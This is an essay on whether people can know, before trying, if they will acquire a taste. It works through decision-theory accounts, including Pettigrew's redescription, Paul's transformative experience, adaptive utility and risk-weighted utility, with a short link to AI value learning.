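# Whether an agent can know its future preferences before acquiring a taste, and what follows for value learning

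## What it means to acquire a taste, and why it is a problem for planning

An acquired taste is a liking that comes only after repeated exposure or practice, often after an unpleasant start. Durian, a large, thorny fruit from Southeast Asia, has a smell so strong that some hotels and public transport services in Singapore and Bangkok ban it. Some people find the smell sweet, many find it repellent, and a good number of those who eat the fruit love it. Suppose a visitor to Singapore who has never eaten durian is deciding whether to buy one at a stall.

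In ordinary planning, a person knows roughly what she likes, estimates what each action will bring, and chooses accordingly. The visitor can find out the price of the fruit and whether it is ripe, but her decision depends mostly on whether she will like it, which she doesn't know. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether she can know this, or sensibly guess it, before she tries the fruit. The same problem comes up with much larger choices, such as learning an instrument, changing career or having a child.

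### Three ways of not knowing

In the simplest case, the person's response is already fixed and she does not yet know what it is. One bite of durian will tell her whether she likes it. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace put off trying the fruit because of its smell, then ate one outdoors in Borneo and, by his own account, became a confirmed durian eater at once. Nothing in him had to change first, so he would probably have liked it a year earlier too.

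Coffee, chilli and opera are different because people's responses to them change with exposure. Chilli is a good example because it is unpleasant at first. Capsaicin, the compound that makes peppers hot, acts on a pain pathway and is strictly an irritant, not a flavour. Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022), in *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*, reviewed 38 studies and identified repeated exposure as one of the strongest influences on who comes to like it. In one of those studies, twelve people in Britain ate a spicy meal at one of two strengths once a week for five weeks, and ratings of both dishes rose between the first week and the last. The sample was very small, but the result agrees with the rest of the review. Genes also accounted for an estimated 18 to 58 per cent of the variation in liking for foods that burn in this way in a Finnish study of twins.

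It is less clear what changes in the chilli eater. *Spicy Personality*, another review, cites evidence that people who often eat capsaicin feel less burn from the same dose, which suggests that they stop noticing the pain. But in the British study liking and burn were positively correlated (0.41), and an American study of a hundred people concluded that the burn does dull, but that this is not the main cause of the liking. Coffee seems to have the opposite effect on perception. *How we learn to like*, a review of research on learned food preferences, reports that frequent drinkers of canned coffee rate its bitterness and aroma as more intense than occasional drinkers do. That compares people who already differ in their habits, so people who taste more in coffee may drink more of it. But if practice does sharpen perception, the novice who rejects a cup and the regular who enjoys it are not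 having quite the same experience, and the novice cannot infer the regular's pleasure from her own first sip.

The lexicon entry *Acquired Taste* (2018), written for students of aesthetics, distinguishes a weak sense, in which a person discovers a taste or learns enough to appreciate something, from a strong sense, in which she builds or moulds a taste, sometimes by forcing herself. The distinction is useful, but for planning it matters more how many tries a taste takes and whether the early ones are misleading. Someone who has studied opera until she can follow it has discovered a taste in the weak sense, but she could not have discovered it in a single evening at the start.

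Parenthood is the standard example of an experience that changes the standards by which a person judges. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change someone's core preferences personally transformative. A woman who now prizes free evenings and long journeys may stop prizing them once she has a child, and may then judge her earlier life by standards she did not hold at the time. The online discussion *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty*, which concerns doubt about one's highest goals, distinguishes goals that shift when people gain status or have children from goals that people find by exploring, for instance by trying new foods or computer science. A man who has learned to like chilli has changed, but he still judges a dinner by how much he enjoys it, whereas a parent may no longer give her own enjoyment the same weight.

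These cases have no sharp boundaries between them, and the person deciding often cannot tell which one she is in. If the visitor hates her first durian, she may always dislike it, or she may be able to learn to like it, as other people have. People who eat durian regularly can tell its sweet notes from the smell of rot, while some newcomers cannot.

### Utilities, probabilities and the function underneath

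Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents what an agent wants by a utility function: a numerical scoring of outcomes that represents what the agent prefers and how strongly. The visitor's might give 10 to a durian she enjoys, −15 to one that makes her gag, and 0 to walking past the stall. Since she does not know which outcome she will get, she weights each score by its probability and adds up the results. In the notation of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2023), the expected utility of a decision d is

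EU(d) = Σₛ P_d(s) · U(s)

where s runs over the possible outcomes, P_d(s) is the probability of s if the agent takes decision d, and U(s) is the utility of s. The rule is to take the decision with the highest expected utility.

The probabilities that an agent assigns before it has the evidence in question are its prior. If the visitor has liked eight in ten of the unfamiliar foods she has tried, she might start with a prior of 0.8 for liking durian. Trying it then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−15) = 5, which beats walking past. If the smell brings her down to 0.5, the same sum comes to −2.5 and she should keep her money. She breaks even at exactly 0.6. The scores here are invented, but the sensitivity is typical: two reasonable people could easily disagree about whether her prior should be 0.5 or 0.7, and that disagreement alone reverses the advice. (The sum also counts a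 single serving. A good first bite would make later ones worth buying, which is a reason to try even at somewhat worse odds.)

Whether to start eating chilli depends on how many meals a person considers. Suppose each of the first five meals scores −2 and every later one scores 3. Someone who considers only the first meal will decline it, while someone who considers ten gets −10 + 15 = 5 and begins. The hard part is arriving at the 3, because she has to score the later meals before she has acquired the taste.

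One way to account for an acquired taste is to suppose that the agent's knowledge changes but its utility function doesn't. A commenter on *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, an online essay on how people find out what they value, says that in the ordinary situation an agent has expected utility before the outcome is known and actual utility afterwards, with the same function at both times. That fits durian well, but it fits chilli only if the function depends on more than the food, because the same dish goes from bad to good.

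This leads to the idea of a deeper utility function, a supposed fixed function that underlies changing tastes and scores a thing together with the agent's response to it. It might give −3 to coffee drunk by someone who finds it bitter and 8 to coffee drunk by someone who savours it. We can write it as U(x, r), where x is the thing and r is the response. Practice changes the drinker's r but not U. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made a similar argument in 1977, explaining changing fashions by a constant demand for social distinction that different clothes satisfy at different times.

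The device is neat but perhaps too easy to use. An economist can nearly always find some fixed function that fits a change of taste after the fact, but the fit doesn't show that the person used any such function before the change. Parenthood is the hardest case. The function has to compare the life of a parent who cares about her child above everything with the life of a childless woman who cares about her freedom, and it isn't obvious where the two scores would come from.

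### Choosing, enjoying and endorsing

So far "preference" has covered several things, as it does in much of the literature. A person can choose something over alternatives. She can enjoy it. She can also endorse it, meaning that on reflection she approves of having it or of being someone who wants it. Economists have often used "preference" to mean only a pattern of choices. In everyday life the three usually occur together, so people rarely need to say which one they mean. But a lapsed vegetarian may choose bacon and enjoy it without endorsing it, and a junior employee may choose the opera every month because her manager goes, and be bored every time.

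The forum post *Preferences are confusing* shows why it matters which of these a person is trying to find out. It begins with the narrowest kind of enjoyment, the immediate good or bad reaction when a food enters the mouth, which it calls a fast-preference. Most people know their fast-preference for steamed broccoli, but for durian they have only a prior built from other foods. The author argues that, for a food this unfamiliar, introspection will hardly predict better than the percentage of foods one has liked in the past, although asking people with similar tastes might help.

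Food is the easy case because the reaction is immediate and varies along few dimensions, so a person eating durian rarely doubts whether she likes it. She also has years of meals to learn from, and she can usually separate the taste from her moral view of the food or from how she expects to feel an hour later.

It is harder for someone to tell whether she likes her job than whether she likes a fruit. A job has far more parts than a mouthful of fruit, and no sense organ detects whether it is going well. Feedback can take months and is mixed up with the effects of everything else in her life. The post gives the example of a worker who might be tired because of her job or because of mould growing unnoticed in her flat. Few people have had enough jobs to generalise from. Whether she morally endorses the work also affects how much she likes doing it, in ways that she may not notice. The post reports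 no measurements, so its claim about how little introspection achieves is one person's judgement. Still, the contrast between the job and the fruit is hard to dispute, and it is a problem for planning because the acquired tastes that people most need to predict (for a profession, a city, a religious practice) are much more like the job.

The three senses can also diverge for a while when someone acquires a taste on purpose. A man teaching himself to like black coffee chooses it every morning, does not enjoy it, and endorses becoming a person who does. The lexicon entry *Acquired Taste* says that such a learner often has to act as if she already had the taste she wants. It adds that she may sincerely wish to enjoy something new, or she may wish to look cultivated. If she wishes to look cultivated, the entry says, she may end up believing that she appreciates contemporary art when she only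 likes to be seen with it. An onlooker could not tell which had happened by counting her gallery visits. The question "will I like it?" therefore requires at least three separate forecasts, because she may go on choosing the thing without enjoying it, or enjoy it and wish that she had never started.

Researchers in artificial intelligence face a similar problem in value learning, where an AI system works out what someone wants from evidence instead of being given a fixed goal. The person whose values it is meant to learn and serve is called its principal. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) sets out three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed for such machines: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source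 of information about them is human behaviour. These principles address the machine's uncertainty, but the principal may also be uncertain about her preferences. A commenter makes this point under *Poker example*, a post about deducing what a player wants from how she plays, which assumes that the player knows her own preferences. An assistant on the visitor's phone that had watched her pass the durian stall every day for a week could not tell from her behaviour whether she dislikes the fruit or has never tried it, and asking her whether she likes it wouldn't help.

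### Four views of what the visitor can know

One view treats an untried taste as an ordinary unknown. Whether the visitor would like durian is a fact she doesn't know, like tomorrow's weather, so she can put a probability on it and calculate expected utility as usual. Paul holds that for some experiences a person cannot assign a value beforehand at all. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) restates this challenge with Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread: someone who has never tasted it has no access to her own utility function for eating it. Others reply that people who have already had the experience can supply the prior, so the visitor should ask how many people like her came to enjoy durian. On the remaining view, she has no taste for or against durian until she has eaten it, perhaps many times, so at the stall she has no preference to know yet.

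## The view that an untried taste is an ordinary unknown

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew worked out in detail how someone could treat an untried taste as an ordinary unknown, like tomorrow's weather. He was replying to L. A. Paul and later came to doubt his answer.

### Moving the ignorance into the world

Redescription means treating ignorance of one's own utilities as ignorance of a fact about the world, so that ordinary expected utility applies. Pettigrew's post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* introduces it with a case about money. A person may enter a room where she will either receive £5 or lose £5, but she has no idea which. She knows what £5 is worth to her, so it would be odd for her to say that she doesn't know her utility for entering. Instead, she considers two possible states of the world, one in which she gains £5 and one in which she loses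 it, and assigns a utility to entering in each. If the states are equally likely and losing £5 is as bad as gaining £5 is good, the expected utility of entering is 0, the same as staying outside, and she may reasonably do either.

The visitor can do the same with durian. She starts with two actions, eating and walking past, and does not know what score to give eating. She then replaces "I do not know my utility for durian" with two possible states of the world, "I am a person who likes it" and "I am not". She can say what eating durian is worth to her in each state, so one known utility function covers both, and she only has to decide how probable each state is. Her liking for durian is now part of the situation she scores, as the ripeness of the fruit already was.

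Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, gives the general recipe. Take every ordinary state S that matters to the decision, and every utility function u₁, …, uₙ that the agent might turn out to have, and combine them into finer states of the form "S, and my utility function is uᵢ". Then score an act A in each finer state by the rule

u(A ∧ S ∧ my utility function is uᵢ) = uᵢ(A ∧ S)

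where ∧ means "and". The rule is close to a definition: if eating durian is worth 10 to someone who likes it, then 10 is the score for eating durian in the state where she likes it. This also stops a regress that might seem to threaten, in which the visitor would need a further utility function to handle her uncertainty about the first, and would be uncertain about that one too. She does need the candidate functions to share a scale, which is a separate problem.

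Pettigrew sees no special difficulty in assigning probabilities to the finer states. The visitor can consider the hypothesis that eating durian is worth 10 to her without knowing what it tastes like, since the hypothesis specifies only a number. The hypothesis is also empirical, so she can collect evidence for and against it in the usual way.

### One scoop of ice cream

Suppose the visitor is at an ice-cream counter that sells durian and vanilla, and she will buy one scoop today and never come back. She knows that she likes vanilla mildly. With invented scores, her decision looks like this:

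| | She likes durian | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Durian scoop | +10 | −8 |
| Vanilla scoop | +2 | +2 |

If she thinks the two states equally likely, the durian scoop comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = +1. Vanilla is a sure +2, so she should order vanilla. For any probability p of liking durian, the durian scoop is worth

10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

and this exceeds 2 when p is greater than 10/18, or about 0.56.

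She should still order vanilla, even though she thinks it more likely than not, at a probability of 0.54, that she would like durian. Compared with vanilla, durian would leave her 8 better off if she likes it and 10 worse off if she doesn't, so it isn't enough to act on whichever taste she most probably has. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020), a philosophy paper, argues that uncertainty about preferences should count in a decision exactly as uncertainty about facts does. It makes the same point with the example of Katherine, who is unsure whether she wants another child. If her preference for another child would be weak and her preference against one would be strong, the risk of having a child she strongly prefers not to have could outweigh the greater probability that she weakly prefers to have one.

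The method also covers tastes that take practice, provided that the states describe how a person would respond over time. The chilli eater who gets through five meals at −2 each has a total of +5 after ten meals if she acquires the taste. But she may be someone who never acquires it, in which case she will give up after five meals with a total of −10. If p is the probability that she is someone who would come to like chilli after five meals, starting is worth 5p − 10(1 − p), or 15p − 10, so she should begin only if p is above two thirds. This differs from the probability that she likes chilli now, since she doesn't yet like it in either state. Redescription therefore works only if there is already a fact about whether she would come to like it, which is a stronger assumption than it was for durian.

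### When she cannot list the possible tastes

The person in the room with the £5 prizes could list everything that might happen, but someone who has never eaten Vegemite can't list every way it might taste. Pettigrew collected descriptions from an online question-and-answer site, and they ranged from a rusty nail soaked in salt water to "a little bit of salty heaven". Vegemite may taste like something he has eaten before, though he doesn't know what. Then he can assign probabilities to the tastes he knows, each of which has a utility he also knows. But it may taste like nothing he has eaten, and then he can't write down the relevant state of the world, let alone say how likely it is.

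His solution is to drop the tastes and keep only the numbers. The value of an act can be written as

V(A) = Σᵤ u × P(my utility for A is u)

where the sum runs over possible utilities instead of possible tastes. He knows something about these even if the taste is entirely new. However nasty Vegemite is, eating it will be better than severe pain, and however good it is, it won't be as valuable as seeing someone he loves happy.

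In one of his examples, the possible utilities of tasting Vegemite are −100, −50, 10, 20 and 30. With no evidence favouring any of them, he might give each a probability of one fifth, as the principle of indifference recommends. The average is then −18, so he should not taste it. But he doesn't know how many possible tastes have each utility. If fifteen had a utility of −50 and only one had each of the other four utilities, spreading his probability evenly over the tastes would lower the average to about −42. The advice is the same here, but it could easily change with other numbers.

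Pettigrew replies that this is an old problem and has nothing to do with taste. Someone who knows only that a handkerchief is red or blue can assign red a probability of one half, or can divide blue into light and dark and assign red one third. That seems right, and it supports the claim that an untried taste is an ordinary unknown. But redescription gives a visitor with no evidence a method and hardly any advice, because it doesn't determine a probability. Some who, like Pettigrew, interpret probability as degree of belief permit almost any prior when there is no evidence, and priors of 0.5 and 0.6 lead to different orders at the ice-cream counter.

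Most people have some evidence about an untried taste, because they have watched or heard from others who tried it. Paul objects that someone who relies on other people's reports to decide about her own life is no longer choosing authentically. Pettigrew replies that she can use the reports to learn about herself. Suppose that 70 per cent of a large random sample from some population assign a high utility to being a parent, and that a member of this population takes 0.7 as the probability that she would too. If she then learned that the people sampled differ drastically from her in everything else they value, she would abandon that figure. Pettigrew argues that this shows she was treating the majority as evidence about herself, rather than following it for its own sake. In the discussion under his post, Paul granted that decision theory can deal with Vegemite in his way, but she thinks it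 unacceptable to make choices like having a child on that basis.

### Whether a utility is something one can be wrong about

Redescription assumes that the visitor has a utility for durian but doesn't know what it is. Many decision theorists would object that an agent really has only preferences, meaning a ranking of options. If the ranking is consistent in certain ways, a theorem guarantees that probabilities and utilities can represent it, but these numbers summarize the ranking and can't explain or justify it. On this view, if the visitor has no settled ranking of durian and vanilla, she has no hidden utility that would settle it. A commenter under Pettigrew's 2014 post raised this objection to both him and Paul.

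Pettigrew accepts that he needs a more substantial notion of utility. He says that when someone asks him to justify a choice, he can cite how likely he thought each outcome was and how much he valued it, not just report that he preferred it. In a reply to a reader of Pettigrew (2023), *Transformative experiences and choosing when you don't know what you value*, he adds that a utility one can be uncertain about probably has to measure some sort of good, such as pleasure, though it needn't be pleasure itself. That is easy to accept for ice cream but harder for a career, where someone can enjoy work they don't endorse, or endorse work they don't enjoy, and it isn't clear whether utility should measure the enjoyment or the endorsement.

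There are also reasons to think that people can be unsure of their preferences even if preferences are all they have. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* appeals to preferences that change gradually. If a man drifts over twenty years from preferring sweet wine to preferring dry, there will be some evening when he can't tell which he prefers, and when it would be unreasonable of him to be certain. The paper also considers the idea that a preference is a disposition to choose, including in situations that never arise. On that view people can still be unsure of their preferences, because they don't always know what they would choose. For durian, the relevant disposition is how the visitor would choose after eating some. She may be certain that she will order vanilla today and have no idea what she would order if she knew the taste of both.

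### Learning the utility function by consuming

In 1975, long before Paul's book, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced adaptive utility, a formal account of people who learn what they like as they go. The consumer's utility function contains an unknown parameter, and she starts with a prior over its possible values. She consumes something, notices how much she enjoyed it, and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule. Her next choice maximises expected utility under the updated probabilities.

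Let θ stand for the value of a durian scoop to the visitor, so that θ is either 10 or −8, and suppose that the counter gives out free tastes on a small spoon. A spoonful is an imperfect guide. Say that someone for whom θ is 10 enjoys the spoonful eight times in ten, and someone for whom θ is −8 enjoys it three times in ten. If the visitor starts at 0.5 and enjoys her spoonful, her probability of liking durian rises to

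(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

and the durian scoop is now worth about 5 to her in expectation, so she orders it. If she dislikes the spoonful, the probability drops to about 0.22, the scoop is worth −4, and she orders vanilla. Throughout, θ has stayed where it was. Only her estimate of it has moved. Because the spoonful is free and might change her order, she has good reason to accept it (a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 says so in general).

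Economists have also tried to account for inconsistent choices with a stochastic utility function, one with a random element, as Cyert and DeGroot (1987) note in *Adaptive Utility*. A shopper who buys durian on Monday and vanilla on Tuesday might have such a function, or she might have learned on Monday that she can't stand durian. Houlding (2008) returned to the learning account for sequences of decisions in *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility*, a doctoral thesis at Durham University.

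Adaptive utility fits durian better than it fits chilli. Suppose the chilli eater takes θ to be how much she enjoys a spicy meal, and assumes it is fixed. Five unpleasant meals will convince her that θ is low, and she will stop just when she might have started to like chilli. Her parameter should instead be whether she is someone who comes to like chilli with practice. The early meals are equally unpleasant either way, so by Bayes' rule they don't change her probability of being such a person. A consumer can therefore update correctly and still go wrong if her model leaves out how tastes develop.

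### Choosing durian as evidence of liking it

Choosing to eat durian might seem to be evidence about whether one likes it, just as eating it is. People do sometimes learn what they want by noticing what they do. Suppose the visitor hears that eight in ten people who order the durian scoop like durian. If her own order would put her in this group, then ordering would raise her probability of liking durian from 0.5 to 0.8, and the scoop would be worth 18 × 0.8 − 8 = 6.4, far more than vanilla. Some decision theorists think an agent should weigh outcomes by their probability given that she performs the act, an approach called evidential decision theory. Someone who applied it to these figures would order the durian, even though she had eaten none and learned nothing about her own palate.

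The answer to this puzzle lies in how the visitor arrives at her order. She computes it from her prior of 0.5 and the scores in the table. The calculation contains her *probability* of liking durian, but her actual liking for it, whatever that may be, doesn't enter into it. If she is a person who likes durian, the calculation yields vanilla, and if she isn't, it yields vanilla all the same. The order is equally probable in both states, so Bayes' rule gives

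P(likes durian | her order) = P(likes durian)

and she learns nothing from it. The figure of eight in ten may well be accurate, but most of the people behind it had eaten durian before, and their orders reflect what they found out. Hers can't reflect that.

Real people don't choose by calculation alone. The smell may attract her slightly, and people whom it attracts may be more likely to enjoy the fruit. The attraction is then the evidence, and she can take it into account before she orders. If she raises her prior to 0.6 because of it and then orders durian, she again learns nothing from the order. She can learn something from her choice only if the attraction sways her without her noticing, and in that case she didn't really choose by the calculation.

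A choice can also alter a taste rather than reveal it. Someone who decides to eat chilli every week may come to like it as a result. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* leaves any dependence between actions and preferences out of its formula, and suggests in a note moving closer to evidential decision theory, or to its causal rival, if the omission causes problems. Pettigrew's account already allows for this dependence, because it assigns probabilities to conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, then S would be the case". The chilli eater can think it probable that she would like chilli if she ate it every week, and improbable that she would like it otherwise, without treating her decision as evidence of anything.

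An onlooker can learn slightly more from the visitor's order than she can. If he knows her scores and sees her buy vanilla, he can infer that she put her chance of liking durian at or below 0.56, but he knows no more than before about whether she would like it.

### Trouble for the risk-averse

Expected utility has a property that makes redescription safe to use. Suppose the visitor has narrowed her utility function down to a few candidates and finds that every one of them gives durian a higher expected utility than vanilla. She then knows how she ranks the two, although she doesn't know her utilities. When she combines the candidates into a single decision by redescription, durian still comes out ahead, because an average of positive differences is positive. (The proof assumes that the facts about her utilities are independent of the other facts that matter, such as whether the fruit is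 ripe.)

But some philosophers propose alternatives to expected utility as accounts of how people *ought* to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* surveys them. One is Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, on which a reasonable person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by R(p), where p is her probability of doing at least that well and R is a function that expresses her attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², she is risk-averse, because an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only one quarter. At the ice-cream counter, a visitor with this second function would score the durian scoop at −8 + 18p². She could coherently require a probability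 of about 0.75, instead of 0.56, before ordering it.

In *Transformative experiences and choosing when you don't know what you value*, Pettigrew shows that the combination of risk aversion and unknown utilities can go badly wrong. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. From what his friends tell him, he concludes that people come in two types. For one type, parenthood is slightly better than remaining child-free whatever the child is like. For the other, it is wonderful if the child's character resembles their own and awful if it doesn't. He doesn't know his type. Remaining child-free scores 0 throughout, and parenthood scores as follows:

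| | Child is similar | Child is different |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going type | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive type | 25 | −7 |

He thinks he is equally likely to be either type and, whichever type he is, equally likely to have either kind of child. The expected utility of parenthood is (1 + 1 + 25 − 7)/4 = 5, so by that measure he should adopt.

Now suppose that he is risk-averse, with R(p) = p². If he is the easy-going type, parenthood is worth a certain 1. If he is the sensitive type, it is worth −7 + ¼ × 32, which is also 1. Whichever type he is, then, he ranks parenthood above remaining child-free. Yet when he applies redescription and treats the four cells as four equally likely states, he starts from −7, adds a three-quarters chance of gaining 8 and then a one-quarter chance of gaining 24 more:

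−7 + (9/16) × 8 + (1/16) × 24 = −1

Parenthood now ranks below remaining child-free. When the agent considered the easy-going type alone, that type's 1 was certain, so he counted it in full. In the combined decision, it is only one of several outcomes better than the −7, and squaring the probabilities reduces its weight. Pettigrew says that cases like this exist for every risk function except the neutral one. He calls the resulting position untenable, because the agent would know that he prefers to adopt and would also prefer not to.

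A reader of the post took it as a reason to return to ordinary expected utility. The reader suggested that people do dread risk, but that the dread is an unpleasant part of the outcome, so they can count it in their utilities without changing the rule. Pettigrew didn't accept this argument against Buchak's theory, and the example isn't a problem for anyone who doesn't accept her theory.

The same reversal can occur without an unknown taste. Suppose a sealed box is one of two kinds. One kind yields 1 for certain, and the other yields 25 or −7 on the toss of a coin. A person with Pettigrew's risk function would accept either kind if she knew which it was, but would refuse the box if she didn't. An unknown taste therefore affects her choice just as an unknown box does, as redescription says it should. But the person with the box can describe her preferences consistently: she prefers to refuse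 it now, and she expects to change her mind when someone tells her what is inside. Pettigrew can't say this about adopting. If his utilities are real quantities that he already has, then he prefers to adopt *now*, whichever type he is. A risk-averse defender of redescription can't escape this conflict by denying that utilities are facts of that kind, because then Pettigrew would have nothing to be uncertain about.

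## The view that no value can be assigned before the experience

L. A. Paul thinks that redescription fails if the visitor wants to choose based on what eating durian will be like, because the visitor then has no reasonable way to assign probabilities to its possible utilities. Paul's main concern is parenthood, and she concludes that nobody can rationally decide for or against having a first child based on what it would be like.

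### Paul's argument

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have her first child. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, reasons about such a case roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, the woman has to calculate expected utility, and for that she needs at least an approximate value for each outcome.
2. Because the choice is about her own life, the value of each outcome depends largely on what it would be like for her to live through it.
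3. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, which means that she cannot know what they are like until she has had them. Having a first child is one of these.
4. If she does not know what an outcome would be like, she has no rational basis for giving it even an approximate value.
5. So she lacks a value that she needs, and the calculation in step 1 cannot start.

Paul allows for plenty of imprecision in the first premise. Ordinary people work with rough values and incomplete lists of outcomes, and she counts them as rational if their estimates are reasonable. But she argues that the prospective mother can't make even a rough estimate.

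The second premise describes how people in affluent modern societies expect one another to decide. Parenting guides tell couples to picture themselves in five or ten years and ask whether they would be content. Paul calls the value they are trying to picture subjective value, which for her covers the beliefs, emotions and desires that come with a way of life as well as its pleasures and pains. She grants that people have often had children for other reasons, such as needing an heir or more help on the farm, and her conclusion does not apply to them. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), a set of replies to critics, she repeats that the decision cannot be rational if it rests on what the chooser thinks parenthood would be like.

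For the third premise, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything science can teach about colour, but when she walks out and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Philosophers disagree about what sort of knowledge this is, but Paul needs only the point that Mary could not have had it in the room. The philosopher David Lewis made the same point about Vegemite, which he had never tasted. He thought that no description, however thorough, would tell him what it was like.

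Mary is also ignorant of whatever depends on the experience. She doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her, and if someone told her that it would frighten her, she still wouldn't know how strong the fear would be. She might guess correctly, but Paul denies that this would make the guess rational. Paul compares a person in this position to a lottery player who doesn't know what the prize is, and so can't say what winning would be worth to him. The comparison supports Paul's view less than it seems to, because most people would pay a penny for such a ticket and few would pay a thousand pounds, so they evidently have some idea of what the prize could be.

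### Vampires and parents

In "Becoming a Vampire", the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul offers the reader a single chance to become a vampire, painlessly and for ever. She would gain new senses and immortal strength, but she would have to avoid sunlight. All her friends have already accepted, and they urge her to join them. They drink only the blood of cows and chickens, and they say that their lives have a meaning they never had before. But they can't explain what being a vampire is like to anyone who is still human, so she has to decide without knowing what she would be choosing or missing.

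Paul thinks people having a first child are in much the same position. A new parent has never seen and touched a child of her own, and pregnancy and birth bring hormonal changes that babysitting does not. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk for the website Edge, Paul gives another reason, which does not depend on biology. The attachment to one particular child matters most about being a parent, and the character of that attachment depends on what the child turns out to be like. She says something similar about a man, deaf from birth, who has built his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. He cannot know what hearing is like before he hears, however carefully he thinks about it.

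The argument applies equally to people who decide against children. A man who stays childless because he is sure he would hate fatherhood has no better grounds than a man who becomes a father because he is sure he would love it. Paul also accepts that if a woman who can't have children grieves because of the experiences she thinks she has lost, her grief is not rational. Paul expects some readers to find this offensive, and adds that the grief is neither wrong nor blameworthy. This consequence is a reason to examine the fourth premise closely. The woman may have only a vague idea of what she has missed, but it seems perverse to say that she has no rational grounds for thinking it would have been good.

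### Preferences that change with the experience

Even if the prospective mother found out exactly what motherhood would be like, she would still face Paul's second problem. An experience can also be personally transformative, changing the preferences she would use to judge it.

In the Edge talk, Paul imagines someone who loves her life without children and doesn't want any. All the research indicates, and all her friends who are parents tell her, that once she has a child she will think parenthood is by far the best way to live. If she ought to maximise utility, it seems that she ought to have the child, because she will assign parenthood a very high utility once she is a parent. But she would then be choosing against everything she now cares about to benefit a later self whose values she does not share. Paul calls this a kind of self-alienation.

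When an experience itself makes people satisfied with having had it, their satisfaction is also weak evidence that they chose well. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems happy, so experts can predict that the next patient will be happy too. Nobody would take this prediction as a good reason to have a lobotomy.

Paul thinks that her two problems make each other worse. Because the woman doesn't know what motherhood is like, she can't tell how her preferences will change. Even if she could decide whether her present or her later preferences should count, she would not know what the later ones are. The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2015) separates the problems in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book. He argues that the real difficulty is the change in a person's deepest values, and that not knowing exactly how a future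 life will feel matters much less. Paul answers in her 2019 replies that the problems can't be separated in the large cases, because the new experience is so profound that it causes the change in the person.

A first taste of durian may surprise someone, but it will hardly change what she cares about. Acquiring a taste falls between this and experiences that do change what a person cares about, and it raises a difficulty that Paul's one-off examples do not. After one painful meal, a chilli eater knows what chilli is like for her now. She still doesn't know what it is like to enjoy the burn, and on Paul's premises she can't know this until she has acquired the taste. A first try would therefore not give her the value she needs to decide whether to acquire the taste.

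### Why Paul thinks probabilities do not help

Decision theorists have rules for people who are too ignorant to assign probabilities. A cautious person can use maximin and choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad, while a hopeful one can use maximax and choose the act whose best outcome is best. Paul points out that both rules still require values. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant in the American Midwest can play safe with the steak or gamble on the seafood, because he knows what good and bad seafood are like. A tourist choosing between marmalade and Vegemite can't use either rule, because he has no idea how good or bad Vegemite could be.

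The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested to Paul that the tourist could list two outcomes, "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". Paul replies that these labels don't supply values. To assign values, the tourist would have to know how intense the deliciousness or disgust would be, which he can learn only by tasting Vegemite. This seems a fair answer to Harman, but it doesn't refute Pettigrew, whose states of the world contain numbers instead of labels.

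Paul's remaining objection is to the probabilities assigned to those numbers. In a note on models that tolerate vague utilities, she says that a prospective parent can't reasonably restrict either the range of utilities or their probabilities. She also worries that relying on other people's reports makes a choice inauthentic. Her example is Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because statistics favour remaining childless. Paul finds this bizarre. Bykvist replies that if Sally wants a child because she wants to be happy, then evidence about happiness bears directly on her own reason, and she gives up no autonomy by using it. He seems right about Sally as Paul describes her. Paul could say that Sally wants something richer than happiness, but then the statistics don't measure what she wants, and she needn't follow them.

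### Neophobia and utilities without a fixed value

Suppose the visitor asks around and estimates a 0.7 probability that she will like durian. With the earlier scores, a durian scoop is worth 18 × 0.7 − 8 = 4.6 to her, and vanilla is worth 2. According to redescription, she would be irrational to order vanilla.

The philosopher John Collins thinks that decision theory should allow for rational neophobia, a reasonable aversion to the unknown. He agrees with Paul that it isn't enough to put probabilities on the unknown utilities. A neophobic visitor prefers vanilla to durian because she knows what vanilla is like, and she need not believe that she would dislike durian.

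She avoids the unknown because she has no forecast that she is willing to rely on, so representing her as deducting a few points for novelty would be a mistake. With a deduction of 3, the durian scoop falls to 1.6 and she orders vanilla. But if her probability rose to 0.8, the scoop would be worth 6.4 − 3 = 3.4, and by this calculation she would again be irrational to refuse it.

Collins suggests that the philosopher Isaac Levi's decision theory might describe her better. Levi allowed utilities to be indeterminate, so an agent may have a set of utility functions without being committed to any one. He had applied the idea to people torn between conflicting values and to the Allais problem, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's choices fit no single utility function under the expected utility rule. In his theory, an option is admissible only if it has the highest expected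 utility according to at least one function in the set.

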